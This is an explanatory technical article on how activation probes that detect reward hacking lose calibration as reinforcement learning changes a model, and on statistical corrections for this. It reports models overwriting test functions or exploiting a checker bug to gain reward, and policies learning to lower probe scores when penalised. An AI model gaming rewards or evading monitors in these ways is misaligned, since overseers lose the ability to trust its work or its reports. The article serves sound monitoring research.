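# Keeping activation probes calibrated during reinforcement learning with label-shift and covariate-shift corrections

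## What does a probe do during reinforcement learning, and when is it calibrated?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether a text has some property, such as whether an answer is correct or a program cheats on its tests. Researchers usually fit a probe once, on a fixed set of labelled examples. The model then changes during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which it tries out responses and a reward makes the better ones more likely. It may cheat more or less often, it may write differently, and the same text may produce a different internal state. As a result, a probe whose probabilities were accurate before the run can be badly miscalibrated halfway through it. Standard statistical corrections exist for data whose base rates or inputs have changed, but whether they can restore a probe's accuracy depends on what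 has changed.

AI companies have a practical interest in activation probes. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a growing worry at Anthropic that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey concludes that activation monitors have become more urgent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

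### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, the activation h, for every token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) record each token's activation at a single fixed layer near the middle of the model. To get one score for a whole text, their simplest probe averages over the tokens. Their more elaborate probes take the highest-scoring token or short stretch instead, so that a brief incriminating passage in a long document can still produce a high score.

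The commonest kind of probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

s(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

To fit w and b, a researcher collects responses with known labels (y = 1 for the behaviour sought, y = 0 otherwise), runs them through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy,

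−y log s(h) − (1 − y) log(1 − s(h)),

which charges a great deal for confident mistakes. At the minimum, the slope of this loss with respect to b is zero, and that happens only when the scores on the fitting data add up to the number of positive cases (provided the researcher puts no extra penalty on b). So the average score equals the share of positives in the fitting set. This matters more than it may seem to. A team that fits its probe on equal numbers of cheating and honest programs builds a base rate of 50% into b, whatever share of programs will cheat in the run itself.

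To turn a score into a decision, the team picks a threshold c and flags every response with s(h) > c. This takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that language models need for the same classification. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The researchers also warn that probes are fragile when the data change.

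### The training loop and the probe's place in it

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with reinforcement learning. A response earns 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. But a response can redefine the function that runs the tests, and so pass without solving the problem. Doing so is reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in how the trainers compute it instead of doing the task.

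Each training step begins with 16 prompts. For each prompt x, the policy (the model under training, seen as a distribution over responses) writes 16 responses u, which makes 256 rollouts. The reward function scores them. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each response with the others to the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. The next step uses new responses from the updated policy. A run on the programming problems lasts 400 steps, or about 100,000 rollouts, and nearly all of them come from a policy that has been updated since the probe was fitted.

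Left alone, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from where it started. Trainers often add a penalty on distance from a reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from before the run. Writing π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model and r for the reward, the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, u)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(u | x) / π₀(u | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient τ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised, so a higher τ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

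A probe can enter this loop at three places.

In the least intrusive use, the probe scores rollouts for people to look at, and the training update ignores the scores. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) fitted a monitor on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, before reinforcement learning had taught it to hack, then applied the monitor unchanged to 553 responses from a version trained for 360 more steps. This monitor compresses the history of activations into a few numbers, and it did better than a plain linear probe used as a baseline. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fitted a monitor on two models, one fine-tuned on no examples of reward hacking and one fine-tuned only on such examples, then applied it to models whose fine-tuning data contained 5%,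 10%, 50% or 90% of them. That was ordinary fine-tuning without a reward, but it shows how far the mixture in use can differ from the mixture in the fitting set.

The second use is filtering, which Wong and colleagues call screening. The trainers drop every flagged rollout before the update, so the policy learns nothing from it. The third use makes the score part of the reward. Wong and colleagues try a fixed penalty for every flagged rollout and also a penalty proportional to the score. The policy can then earn more reward by lowering the score, and their policies learned to do so under these penalties.

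### The running example

In this invented example, a team calibrates a reward-hacking probe on a policy that hacks in 20% of its rollouts. At the team's threshold, the probe flags 90% of hacks (a true positive rate of 0.90) and 5% of honest rollouts (a false positive rate of 0.05). Out of 1,000 rollouts, it flags 180 of the 200 hacks and 40 of the 800 honest rollouts, so 180 of the 220 flagged rollouts, or 82%, are hacks.

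Now suppose that training reduces hacking to only 2% of rollouts, while the remaining hacks look just like the old hacks and the honest rollouts look just like the old honest ones.

| Per 1,000 rollouts | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Honest rollouts flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Hacks missed | 20 | 2 |
| Honest rollouts passed | 760 | 931 |
| Share of flags that are hacks | 82% | 27% |

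The probe discriminates as well as before. Its true positive rate is still 0.90 and its false positive rate is still 0.05, but the share of its flags that are correct has fallen from four in five to just over one in four.

### Ranking without calibration

Two separate virtues are at work here. A probe is calibrated when its scores match frequencies: for every value v,

P(y = 1 | s(h) = v) = v,

so that of all rollouts with a score of 0.7, about 70% are hacks. AUROC measures something else, the chance that a random hack scores above a random honest rollout. It depends only on the order of the scores. Take a perfectly calibrated probe and halve every score: no pair of rollouts changes places, the AUROC stays where it was, and every probability above zero is wrong.

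A change in the base rate also makes the probe miscalibrated without changing its AUROC, even if the probe itself stays the same. AUROC measures how often a hack scores higher than an honest rollout, so it doesn't depend on how common hacks are, but the probability that a rollout with a given score is a hack does. When the base rate in the example falls from 20% to 2%, the odds of a hack fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 49, a factor of 12.25. Because hacks and honest rollouts each keep their old distribution of scores, the odds at every score fall by the same factor. A rollout with a score of 0.7 now has a 16% chance of being a hack, and one with a score of 0.5 has a chance of about 7.5%. Every score strictly between 0 and 1 is too high.

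This is why a high AUROC on a later checkpoint does not show that a probe is calibrated. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report an AUROC of 0.995 for single tokens in the updated model's responses, which means that a random hacking token scores higher than a random non-hacking one 99.5% of the time. They flag a whole response if at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7. This rule caught every response labelled as a hack, with 14 false alarms. But it uses 0.7 only as a cutoff, so it would work just as well if 40% or 95% of the tokens scoring 0.7 were hacking tokens.

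The word "calibrate" can mislead. Wong and colleagues use it to mean choosing a monitor's threshold, which they set so that the probe flags 5% of the negative cases in a validation set. Such a threshold can work even if the probe's scores aren't meaningful as probabilities.

### Which uses need true probabilities

Many uses of a probe require only that it rank rollouts well. A team that sends the 50 most suspicious rollouts of the day to human reviewers just needs the hacks to be near the top of the list. Ranking is also enough for a filter that drops the highest-scoring tenth of every batch, or for picking the least suspicious of several responses to one prompt.

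Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate is more demanding, and the requirements depend on the guarantee. A guarantee that at most 5% of honest rollouts are flagged holds under any change in the base rate, as long as the distribution of probe scores on honest rollouts stays the same. A guarantee that at least 80% of flagged rollouts are hacks does not carry over to a new base rate, as the table shows. Teams that discard or punish flagged rollouts usually care about the second guarantee, but a validation set gives them the first.

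Decisions that weigh one kind of error against another need the probability itself. Suppose that training on a hack does four times as much harm as discarding an honest solution. Dropping a rollout then reduces expected harm when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2, where p is the probability that the rollout is a hack. With a calibrated probe, the team drops every rollout that scores above 0.2. After the fall to a 2% base rate, a true probability of 0.2 corresponds to a score of about 0.75, so a team that keeps the old threshold discards many honest solutions for no benefit. Penalties proportional to the score also depend on calibration, because if the scores rise or fall, the penalty changes relative to the task reward, even when the ranking is perfect.

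Estimates of how common a behaviour is may be the most vulnerable to a change in the base rate. A calibrated probe's average score equals the base rate, which makes it a tempting measure to put on a dashboard, and the share of rollouts flagged is even more tempting. In the running example, the probe flags 22% of rollouts when 20% are hacks, but the two figures are close only because the 20 misses cancel out half of the 40 false alarms. At a base rate of 2%, the probe flags 6.7% of rollouts, more than three times the true rate.

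### Three ways for the data to change

Let p₀ be the joint distribution of activations h and labels y on which the team calibrated the probe, and let pₜ be the joint distribution at training step t. Each factors as p(y) p(h | y), the base rate times the distribution of activations within each class, or as p(h) p(y | h), the distribution of activations times the probability of a hack given the activations. Each standard correction assumes that one of these factors is the same under p₀ and pₜ.

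**Label shift** is a change in how common each class is, while each class looks the same as before:

pₜ(y) ≠ p₀(y), pₜ(h | y) = p₀(h | y).

Influenza is the textbook example of label shift. It is far more common in January than in July but causes the same fever and cough in both months, so a doctor who sees these symptoms in January should suspect influenza more strongly. The fall from 20% to 2% above is also a pure label shift, so the probe's true and false positive rates stay the same, but its probabilities become wrong in a predictable way.

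**Covariate shift** is a change in which inputs turn up, while the chance of the label at any given input stays the same:

pₜ(h) ≠ p₀(h), pₜ(y | h) = p₀(y | h).

Under covariate shift, training changes how often different activations occur, but not the chance that a rollout with a given activation is a hack. A probe that gave this exact chance for every activation would stay calibrated, but real probes are calibrated only on average across rollouts with the same score. Suppose the rollouts with a score of 0.3 come in two equally common kinds, one with a 10% chance of being a hack and the other with a 50% chance. The score is correct for the group as a whole. If training then makes the second kind more common, the group's true frequency of hacks rises towards 50% while the score stays at 0.3, even though the chance of a hack within each kind is unchanged. The change in mix can also shift the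 probe's true and false positive rates.

The last possibility is **a change in the relation itself**, which statisticians often call concept shift. The chance of a hack at a given activation changes, and a new base rate alone cannot account for it, because the classes no longer look the same either:

pₜ(y | h) ≠ p₀(y | h), pₜ(h | y) ≠ p₀(h | y).

When young reviewers began to use "sick" as praise, a program that had learned to treat the word as a complaint misclassified exactly the sentences it had been most confident about. Similarly, in the running example, the policy might find a new hack whose activations resemble those of honest code. The probe's true positive rate could then drop from 0.90 to 0.30 while the base rate stayed at 20%. The team could not correct for this by reweighting its old labelled rollouts, because they would contain no examples of the new hack.

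## How far do behaviour and activations move during training?

Activations from a rollout at step 300 differ from those at step 0 for two reasons. Training changes the text the policy writes, and it also changes the weights, so the same text produces different activations. A live probe's scores reflect both changes, so the scores alone cannot separate them. Researchers have measured each change in settings where the probe's score is not used in the reward.

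### Separating the text from the weights

Let f₀(x, u) be the activation that the original weights compute at a chosen layer and token for prompt x and response u, and let fₜ(x, u) be the activation at the same layer and token under the weights at step t. Running both the old and new weights on both old and new text gives four sets of activations.

| | Read by the original weights | Read by the current weights |
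|---|---|---|
| Old transcripts | The calibration data | Only the weights have changed |
| Current rollouts | Only the text has changed | What a live probe sees |

To fill the top right cell, a team saves some labelled rollouts when it calibrates the probe and replays them later. At step t, it runs the same tokens through the current checkpoint, without sampling new ones, and reads h at the same layer and token as before. The text and labels are fixed, so any difference between fₜ(x, u) and f₀(x, u) comes from the weights. One common summary of this difference is the relative distance, ‖fₜ − f₀‖ / ‖f₀‖. Another is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles.

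Old transcripts come only from the old policy, so they don't include a hack that first appears at step 200. A careful team also runs recent rollouts through both checkpoints.

The bottom left cell also describes a way to run the probe. If the trainers always read activations from a frozen reference model, the map from text to activation never changes, and only new text can move the scores. This requires one pass through the reference model for each rollout, but a run with a KL penalty usually makes that pass anyway to get the reference model's probability for every token. The drawback is that the frozen model processes only the rollout's text, so the probe misses anything the policy represents but does not write down, and detecting that is much of the reason for using a probe.

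A reference model described as frozen may still change during training. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) read their probe from what they call a frozen reference model in the runs that use the probe as the reward. But they reload that model from the latest checkpoint each round, so changes to the weights still affect the probe's readings.

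### Behaviour can flip within a few steps

The largest changes come from reward hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps. As in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, a response could earn the full reward by overwriting the function that runs the tests, though no prompt suggested this. After training, Phi hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Models trained without the ability to overwrite the function hacked on 2.5% and 1.9% when they could overwrite it at test time.

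During roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new assertions. From step 10 to about step 25, the policy mostly made honest attempts. It then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always pass. Wu and Tang saw this pattern in both models across five random seeds. They attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of reward from honest attempts. Their evidence is that Phi never went back to hacking on easier problems, though Llama did, and that hacking returned sooner when they lowered the cap on how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update.

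The base rate fell and then rose, and the hacks at step 50 were a different kind of program from those at step 5. Both changes complicate probe calibration. A team that collected its labelled hacks in the first ten steps would have collected the kind that the policy soon stopped producing.

Behaviour can change even faster. In a toy experiment from July 2026, the experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on simple arithmetic with a planted bug in the reward checker, which accepted one particular wrong answer that the prompt displayed as a hint. In about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0 to 1 and true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0. A probe fitted on the resulting rollouts separated hacks from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but so did comparing the answer with the hint. Recalibrating monthly or even hourly is of little use if the base rate can go from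 0 to 1 between two checkpoints.

Yeung and Ramaswamy report a milder case, in which the label y = 1 means a correct answer. Their task is Countdown, in which the model gets three or four small integers and a target, and must write an equation that uses each integer exactly once and reaches the target. A program checks the result, so every rollout has a trusted label. They started from a Qwen2.5-0.5B model already trained on worked examples of the task, then gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the checker's verdict as the reward. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. Those figures come from a test split of only 50 problems, but the trained model scored a similar 54.9% on 406 held-out problems.

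### The same text read by changed weights

The July 2026 experimenter also replayed transcripts, using a run of the arithmetic task without the bug. Training raised the accuracy of sampled answers from 0.50 to 0.89 and changed each weight matrix by about 0.03% on average. When the experimenter fed the same correct solutions through the models from before and after training, the activations hardly differed near the input, but the relative distance between them grew with depth and reached about 0.25 at the last layer.

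To test whether such a small change in the weights moved the deep activations so much simply because small errors compound from layer to layer, the experimenter added random noise of the same size to the original weights. The noise moved the deep activations about a hundred times less than training did. The training update had pushed in a consistent direction, and the movement of the activations was concentrated too. In the early to middle layers, a single direction accounted for 40 to 50% of the movement, and five directions accounted for 60 to 77%.

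These results come from one small model on one toy task, with a single seed for each run. The replayed transcripts were all correct solutions, so the results don't show how activations moved on wrong answers or hacks. Still, if the growth with depth holds elsewhere, it is a reason to read a probe from the middle of the model rather than from its last layers.

Activations moved far less in other replays. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. On a fixed set of safe and unsafe prompts, the relative distance was 0.006 to 0.018, and the AUROC of a probe from the original model changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos warns against treating this as evidence that probes survive reinforcement learning, because models that have barely changed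 cannot test that. The choice of text may also matter, since these were short prompts that the models had not written, while the arithmetic experiment replayed worked solutions, the kind of text that training had rewarded.

Wu and Tang used a different kind of fixed text. For each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated) they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept and have nothing to do with code. One sentence of a pair might propose closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, and its partner proposes fixing the problem. They ran 60 pairs through the model, took the last token's activation h⁺ or h⁻ for each sentence, and averaged the differences:

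d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

The vector d is the concept's direction, and the projection h·d is a rollout's score. The right sentence scored higher in all 20 held-out pairs. Directions extracted afresh from the model trained with write access and from the one trained without it all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals. The shortcut direction in Phi therefore barely changed, even though hacking went from rare to nearly universal.

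The scores on rollouts did move. The average shortcut score stayed flat in the honest runs and climbed with the hacking rate in the others, and it separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as verbosity and formality. That is what one would hope to see if the text had changed and the reading of it had not. (Wu and Tang go on to cut the reward of rollouts with high shortcut scores, which brought hacking down to 24.9% and 15.1%.)

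Many comparisons of models before and after training don't separate changes in behaviour from changes in activations. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how strongly each internal connection contributes to a model's predictions on mathematics problems. In three pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning generally increased these contributions and spread them more evenly across connections. A fourth pair, trained on fixed preference data, showed no consistent change. However, the study measured each model on its own solutions, so the results may partly reflect differences in the text. The researchers reduced these differences, but did not remove them, by keeping only problems that both models solved at similar length.

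Fine-tuning in general seems to reuse a model's existing features. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, examines sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into interpretable features. Autoencoders from base models also work well on the chat models built from them. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to "feature drift", in which the features remain relevant but switch on in different contexts or with different strength. A probe's direction is therefore probably still meaningful after training, but the meaning of a given score along it may have changed.

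### Ranking mostly survives reinforcement learning

A probe can be refitted on each new checkpoint or carried over unchanged, and reports of high AUROC after training often describe refitted probes. In the Countdown study, Yeung and Ramaswamy used the layer-16 activation at the token that closes the model's reasoning. On the 406 held-out problems, a probe fitted to the model before reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.904, and a new probe fitted to the trained model had 0.980. Their abstract gives slightly different figures, 0.912 and 0.982. For a team with an old probe, the relevant figure is 0.953, the AUROC of the earlier checkpoint's probe when applied unchanged to the trained model. The refitted probe reached 0.982.

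So the old probe ranked the new model's answers better than it had ranked the old model's. Training had made correctness easier to read from the activations, and the old probe captured most of that improvement. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for refitted probes. On OLMo-3, an open model family, truth probes had lower error on the post-trained versions than on the base model at every label count tested. But when Yeung and Ramaswamy read activations at phrases that express confidence, such as "this works", the refitted probe's AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.852.

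The Countdown probe ranked answers very well. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, and 98% of the answers in the top-scoring half were correct.

Supervised fine-tuning can degrade an old probe more. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied four kinds of existing safety probe to fine-tuned versions of two models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the comparisons, depending on the fine-tuning method. Training new probes on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there but had moved away from the old probe's direction. Probes for private information degraded most and those for refusal least.

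### Stable directions can hide moving scores

None of these results shows that a probe's probabilities stay right. Let z = w·h + b be the probe's raw score before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and suppose that z was calibrated before training. Now suppose that training turns every raw score on the same transcripts into

z′ = a·z + c, with a > 0.

The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the probe outputs σ(z′), where σ is the sigmoid function, while the true probability is σ((z′ − c)/a). With an offset of c = 1 and a spread of a = 1, an output of 0.70 corresponds to a true probability of 0.46. With c = 0 and a = 0.5, an output of 0.70 corresponds to 0.84, and an output of 0.30 to 0.16.

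Cosine similarity doesn't detect this either. Wu and Tang's direction d is an average of differences, so if training adds the same vector to every activation, the vector cancels and d does not change, but every score h·d moves by the same amount. If training doubles the length of every activation, d doubles in length and keeps its cosine of 1, while the scores spread out to twice their range. Their measurement therefore rules out a rotation of the three concepts on those sentences, but not an offset or a change of spread.

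Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran the same prompts through 16 pairs of public models. They kept a probe for harmful requests unchanged, along with its threshold, which they had set to flag 1% of benign prompts. In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version raised the share of benign prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Scores rose for benign and harmful prompts together, so the share of harmful prompts flagged also rose, from 40% to 79%. In a later Mistral update, scores fell and the share of harmful prompts flagged dropped from 74% to 37%, again with hardly any change in AUROC.

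Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores explain most of this. In a second batch of comparisons, with predictions registered in advance, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% when they only shifted the scores.

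How far activations move during training is a poor guide to how much training harms a probe. The probe's raw score changes by w·(fₜ − f₀), where w is the probe's direction, so only movement along w affects it. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a safety dataset for 25 steps, the average benign activation moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), yet the share of harmful prompts flagged rose by 27 percentage points. After 400 steps, the activations had moved only about half as far as after 25.

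The same study found that the probes' false positive rate changed little during reinforcement learning. OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, another open model, both finish training with reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards. Across that stage, the rate changed by a factor of 1.06 for OLMo-2 and 0.91 for Tulu-3. But these probes classify whether users' requests are harmful, using a fixed set of prompts, so the result is only limited reassurance for reward-hacking probes, which must classify the policy's own outputs while training may be rewarding the behaviour they are meant to detect.

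Probes can become miscalibrated on new text even when the model's weights haven't changed. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. Probes fitted on English kept a useful ranking in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates across languages. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that calibration also varied by dataset and that their probes mostly understated the stakes.

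### Calibration error across checkpoints

A team could measure calibration directly at each checkpoint by sorting fresh rollouts into bins by probe score and comparing each bin's average score with its share of positives. The average gap across bins is the expected calibration error. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published this error for a language model's probe at each checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run. Duan recorded it for supervised fine-tuning, but used AUROC to judge whether a probe had gone stale. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) deliberately omits it because its probes were fitted on rebalanced classes, so their scores are meaningful only for ranking.

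The closest work is an anonymous conference submission from October 2026, which Shire and Kim describe. It tracks probes that predict the errors of vision-language models across post-training. It finds that the probes' rankings hold but their probabilities drift out of calibration, mostly because the scores shift together.

The Countdown study contains a rough hint of the same thing. On the held-out problems, Yeung and Ramaswamy could estimate the trained model's accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points from the probe's average score. They also logged that average at the start of two further runs, before the probe had influenced any update. It was 0.452 on the trained model, whose true accuracy was 0.572, and 0.471 on the model from before reinforcement learning, whose true accuracy was 0.298. If the probe had scored correct answers the same way on both models, and incorrect answers likewise,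 its average should have been much lower on the weaker model, but it was slightly higher.

Two averages can't establish a calibration curve, and each may come from a single batch. A small laboratory could collect the missing data, because the Countdown checker labels every rollout automatically and Yeung and Ramaswamy report a computing cost of about $265 for their whole project.

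## Is the change a label shift, a covariate shift or neither?

Until someone measures probe calibration at each checkpoint, the best guide is the exact formula for the optimal policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The formula shows which shift each kind of reward produces.

### The policy that training aims for

Let R(x, u) be the whole reward for response u to prompt x, including any penalty from a probe. The policy that maximises E[R(x, u)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) is

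π*(u | x) = π₀(u | x) · exp(R(x, u)/τ) / Z(x).

Training multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(R/τ), then divides by Z(x), the total for that prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive this for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and read it as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(R/τ) as the evidence. Dymetman (2026) traces the formula to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007 in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

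The proof rests on one identity, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives in the same notation:

E[R] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the left side is largest when π = π*.

The formula also describes a selection process in which we draw responses from the old model and keep each one with a probability proportional to exp(R/τ). The kept responses have the distribution π*. The kind of shift depends on what determines the probability of keeping a response.

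### Three kinds of reward

Assume for now that there is a single prompt and that a given text always produces the same activation. Suppose also that the reward depends on a response only through its activation and its label, so that R = g(h, y). Adding up all the responses that share an activation and a label gives

p*(h, y) = p₀(h, y) · exp(g(h, y)/τ) / Z.

If the reward depends only on the label, the change is a pure label shift. In the Countdown task, for example, the model is rewarded for correct answers and the probe estimates correctness. Training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so correct responses become more common but p(h | y) doesn't change. In the running example, a penalty of about 2.5τ on every hack would produce the fall in hacks from 20% to 2%.

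Pure label shift is rarer than it looks. Wong and colleagues reward passing the tests, so a successful hack and a correct honest solution earn the same reward, while a failed honest attempt earns less. Training therefore favours correct honest rollouts over failed ones. This changes the distribution of activations that a hacking probe reads from honest rollouts, so the shift is no longer a pure label shift.

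If the reward depends only on the activation, as it would if it were only a probe penalty, the result is a pure covariate shift. The probabilities of hacks and honest rollouts with the same activation change by the same factor, so p(y | h) stays the same. Covariate shift can still miscalibrate a probe whose scores are right only on average, but not if the penalty depends only on the score. The probability of every rollout with a score of 0.3 then changes by the same factor, so the proportion of hacks at that score stays the same. A calibrated probe therefore stays calibrated without correction, even though training uses it as a penalty.

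Usually both kinds of reward act at once: the task reward favours hacks and the probe penalises whatever resembles one. Suppose that a hack earns Δ more than an honest rollout with the same activation, whatever that activation is, so that g(h, y) = b(h) + Δ · y. Dividing p*(h, 1) by p*(h, 0) cancels both b(h) and Z, which leaves

p*(1 | h) / p*(0 | h) = exp(Δ/τ) · p₀(1 | h) / p₀(0 | h).

This is neither a label shift nor a covariate shift, since both p(h | y) and p(y | h) have changed. But the log-odds of a hack have risen by the same amount, Δ/τ, at every activation. A logistic probe's log-odds are w·h + b, so adding Δ/τ to b corrects for the change.

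### The running example under a penalty

In the invented example, the team now penalises every flagged rollout by 3τ, which multiplies its probability by exp(−3), or about 0.05. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the 180 flagged hacks fall to 9 and the 40 flagged honest rollouts fall to 2, while the other 780 stay at 780. Rescaling the total of 791 to 1,000 gives the middle column below. In the last column, hacks also receive an extra reward of 2τ, which multiplies their probability by exp(2), or about 7.4.

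| Per 1,000 rollouts | Before training | Penalty only | Penalty and extra reward for hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, flagged | 180 | 11 | 68 |
| Hack, not flagged | 20 | 25 | 151 |
| Honest, flagged | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest, not flagged | 760 | 961 | 779 |
| *Hack rate* | 20% | 3.7% | 21.9% |
| *True positive rate* | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| *Share of flagged that are hacks* | 82% | 82% | 97% |
| *Share of unflagged that are hacks* | 2.6% | 2.6% | 16% |

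With the penalty alone, the true positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.31 because the policy has mostly stopped writing the hacks that the probe catches. A flagged rollout is still as likely to be a hack as before, and so is an unflagged one, so a team that tracked only the true positive rate would wrongly conclude that the probe had broken. The fall in the hack rate also slightly overstates the penalty's benefit, because undetected hacks rise from 20 to 25 per 1,000 rollouts as rescaling gives them part of the probability that the flagged rollouts lost.

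The last column is more worrying because the hack rate is back above where it started, but the share of rollouts flagged has dropped from 22% to 7%. Someone watching a dashboard of flags would think hacking had fallen by two thirds, when about one in six unflagged rollouts is a hack. Adding 2 to the log-odds gives the right probability of a hack in both groups, raising it from 82% to 97% for flagged rollouts and from 2.6% to 16% for unflagged ones.

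Using the wrong correction can be worse than using none. The usual correction for label shift multiplies the odds at every score by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. In the middle column, where the probe needs no correction, this ratio is 0.15, which would lower the estimate for flagged rollouts from a correct 82% to 41%. In the last column, the ratio is 1.12 but the correct factor is 7.4, so unflagged rollouts would get an estimate of 2.9% instead of 16%. This error would occur even if the team knew the exact new base rate, which it would first have to estimate.

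He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, proposed the general form of this third case, in which the new distribution is the old one multiplied by a function of the input and a function of the label. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, derived the correction for it, which is the label-shift correction with an extra constant. In the last column, that constant is about 6.6 (7.4 divided by 1.12). Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, showed that any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

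Unlabelled data from the new distribution do not determine the constant on their own. Nor can a team look up Δ/τ in its settings, because Δ depends on things like how often honest attempts fail the tests. But Tasche (2022) proves that, with only two classes, the new base rate and the new mix of activations together determine the constant. A team could therefore calculate it after measuring the hack rate in an audit sample, provided that the shift has this form.

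### Where the derivation stops holding

Real runs use many prompts, and Z(x) differs between them. Suppose the old policy hacks 2% of the time on half the prompts and 38% on the other half, and training multiplies the odds of a hack by exp(2). The two rates rise to 13% and 82%. The first group used to supply 5% of all hacks and now supplies 14%. If hacks in the two groups look different, training changes what the average hack looks like, even though the shift on each prompt is a pure label shift.

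The constant correction still partly works. An activation usually contains much information about the prompt. If it identified the prompt completely, Z(x) would depend only on h and would cancel from the odds, just as a reward that depends only on h does. A probe that gave the right probability at each activation would then still need only the one constant, but a probe that is right only on average across prompts would need more than a constant, because the mix of prompts at each score changes.

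Under some training objectives, the constant also varies between prompts. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) study pass@k, which rewards the policy if at least one of k attempts at a prompt succeeds. The optimal policy keeps its exponential form, but the log-odds of a correct answer rise by k(1 − q)^(k−1)/τ, where q is the trained policy's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, the rise is 2.9/τ on a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.004/τ on one with a 90% success rate, so no single constant could correct a probe for both.

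Then there is the question of whether the run reaches the optimum at all. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a condition that a team could check. At the optimum, the quantity

R(x, u) − τ · log(π(u | x) / π₀(u | x))

is the same for every response to a given prompt. Trainers who sample 16 responses per prompt and compute a KL penalty already have all of these numbers, and a wide spread within a prompt means that the policy is still far from π*. Stopping early is not fatal in itself, since any policy proportional to π₀ · exp(cR) has the same three cases, with c in place of 1/τ. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its responses. An update that makes one hack more likely can also make similar-looking responses more likely, whatever they earn.

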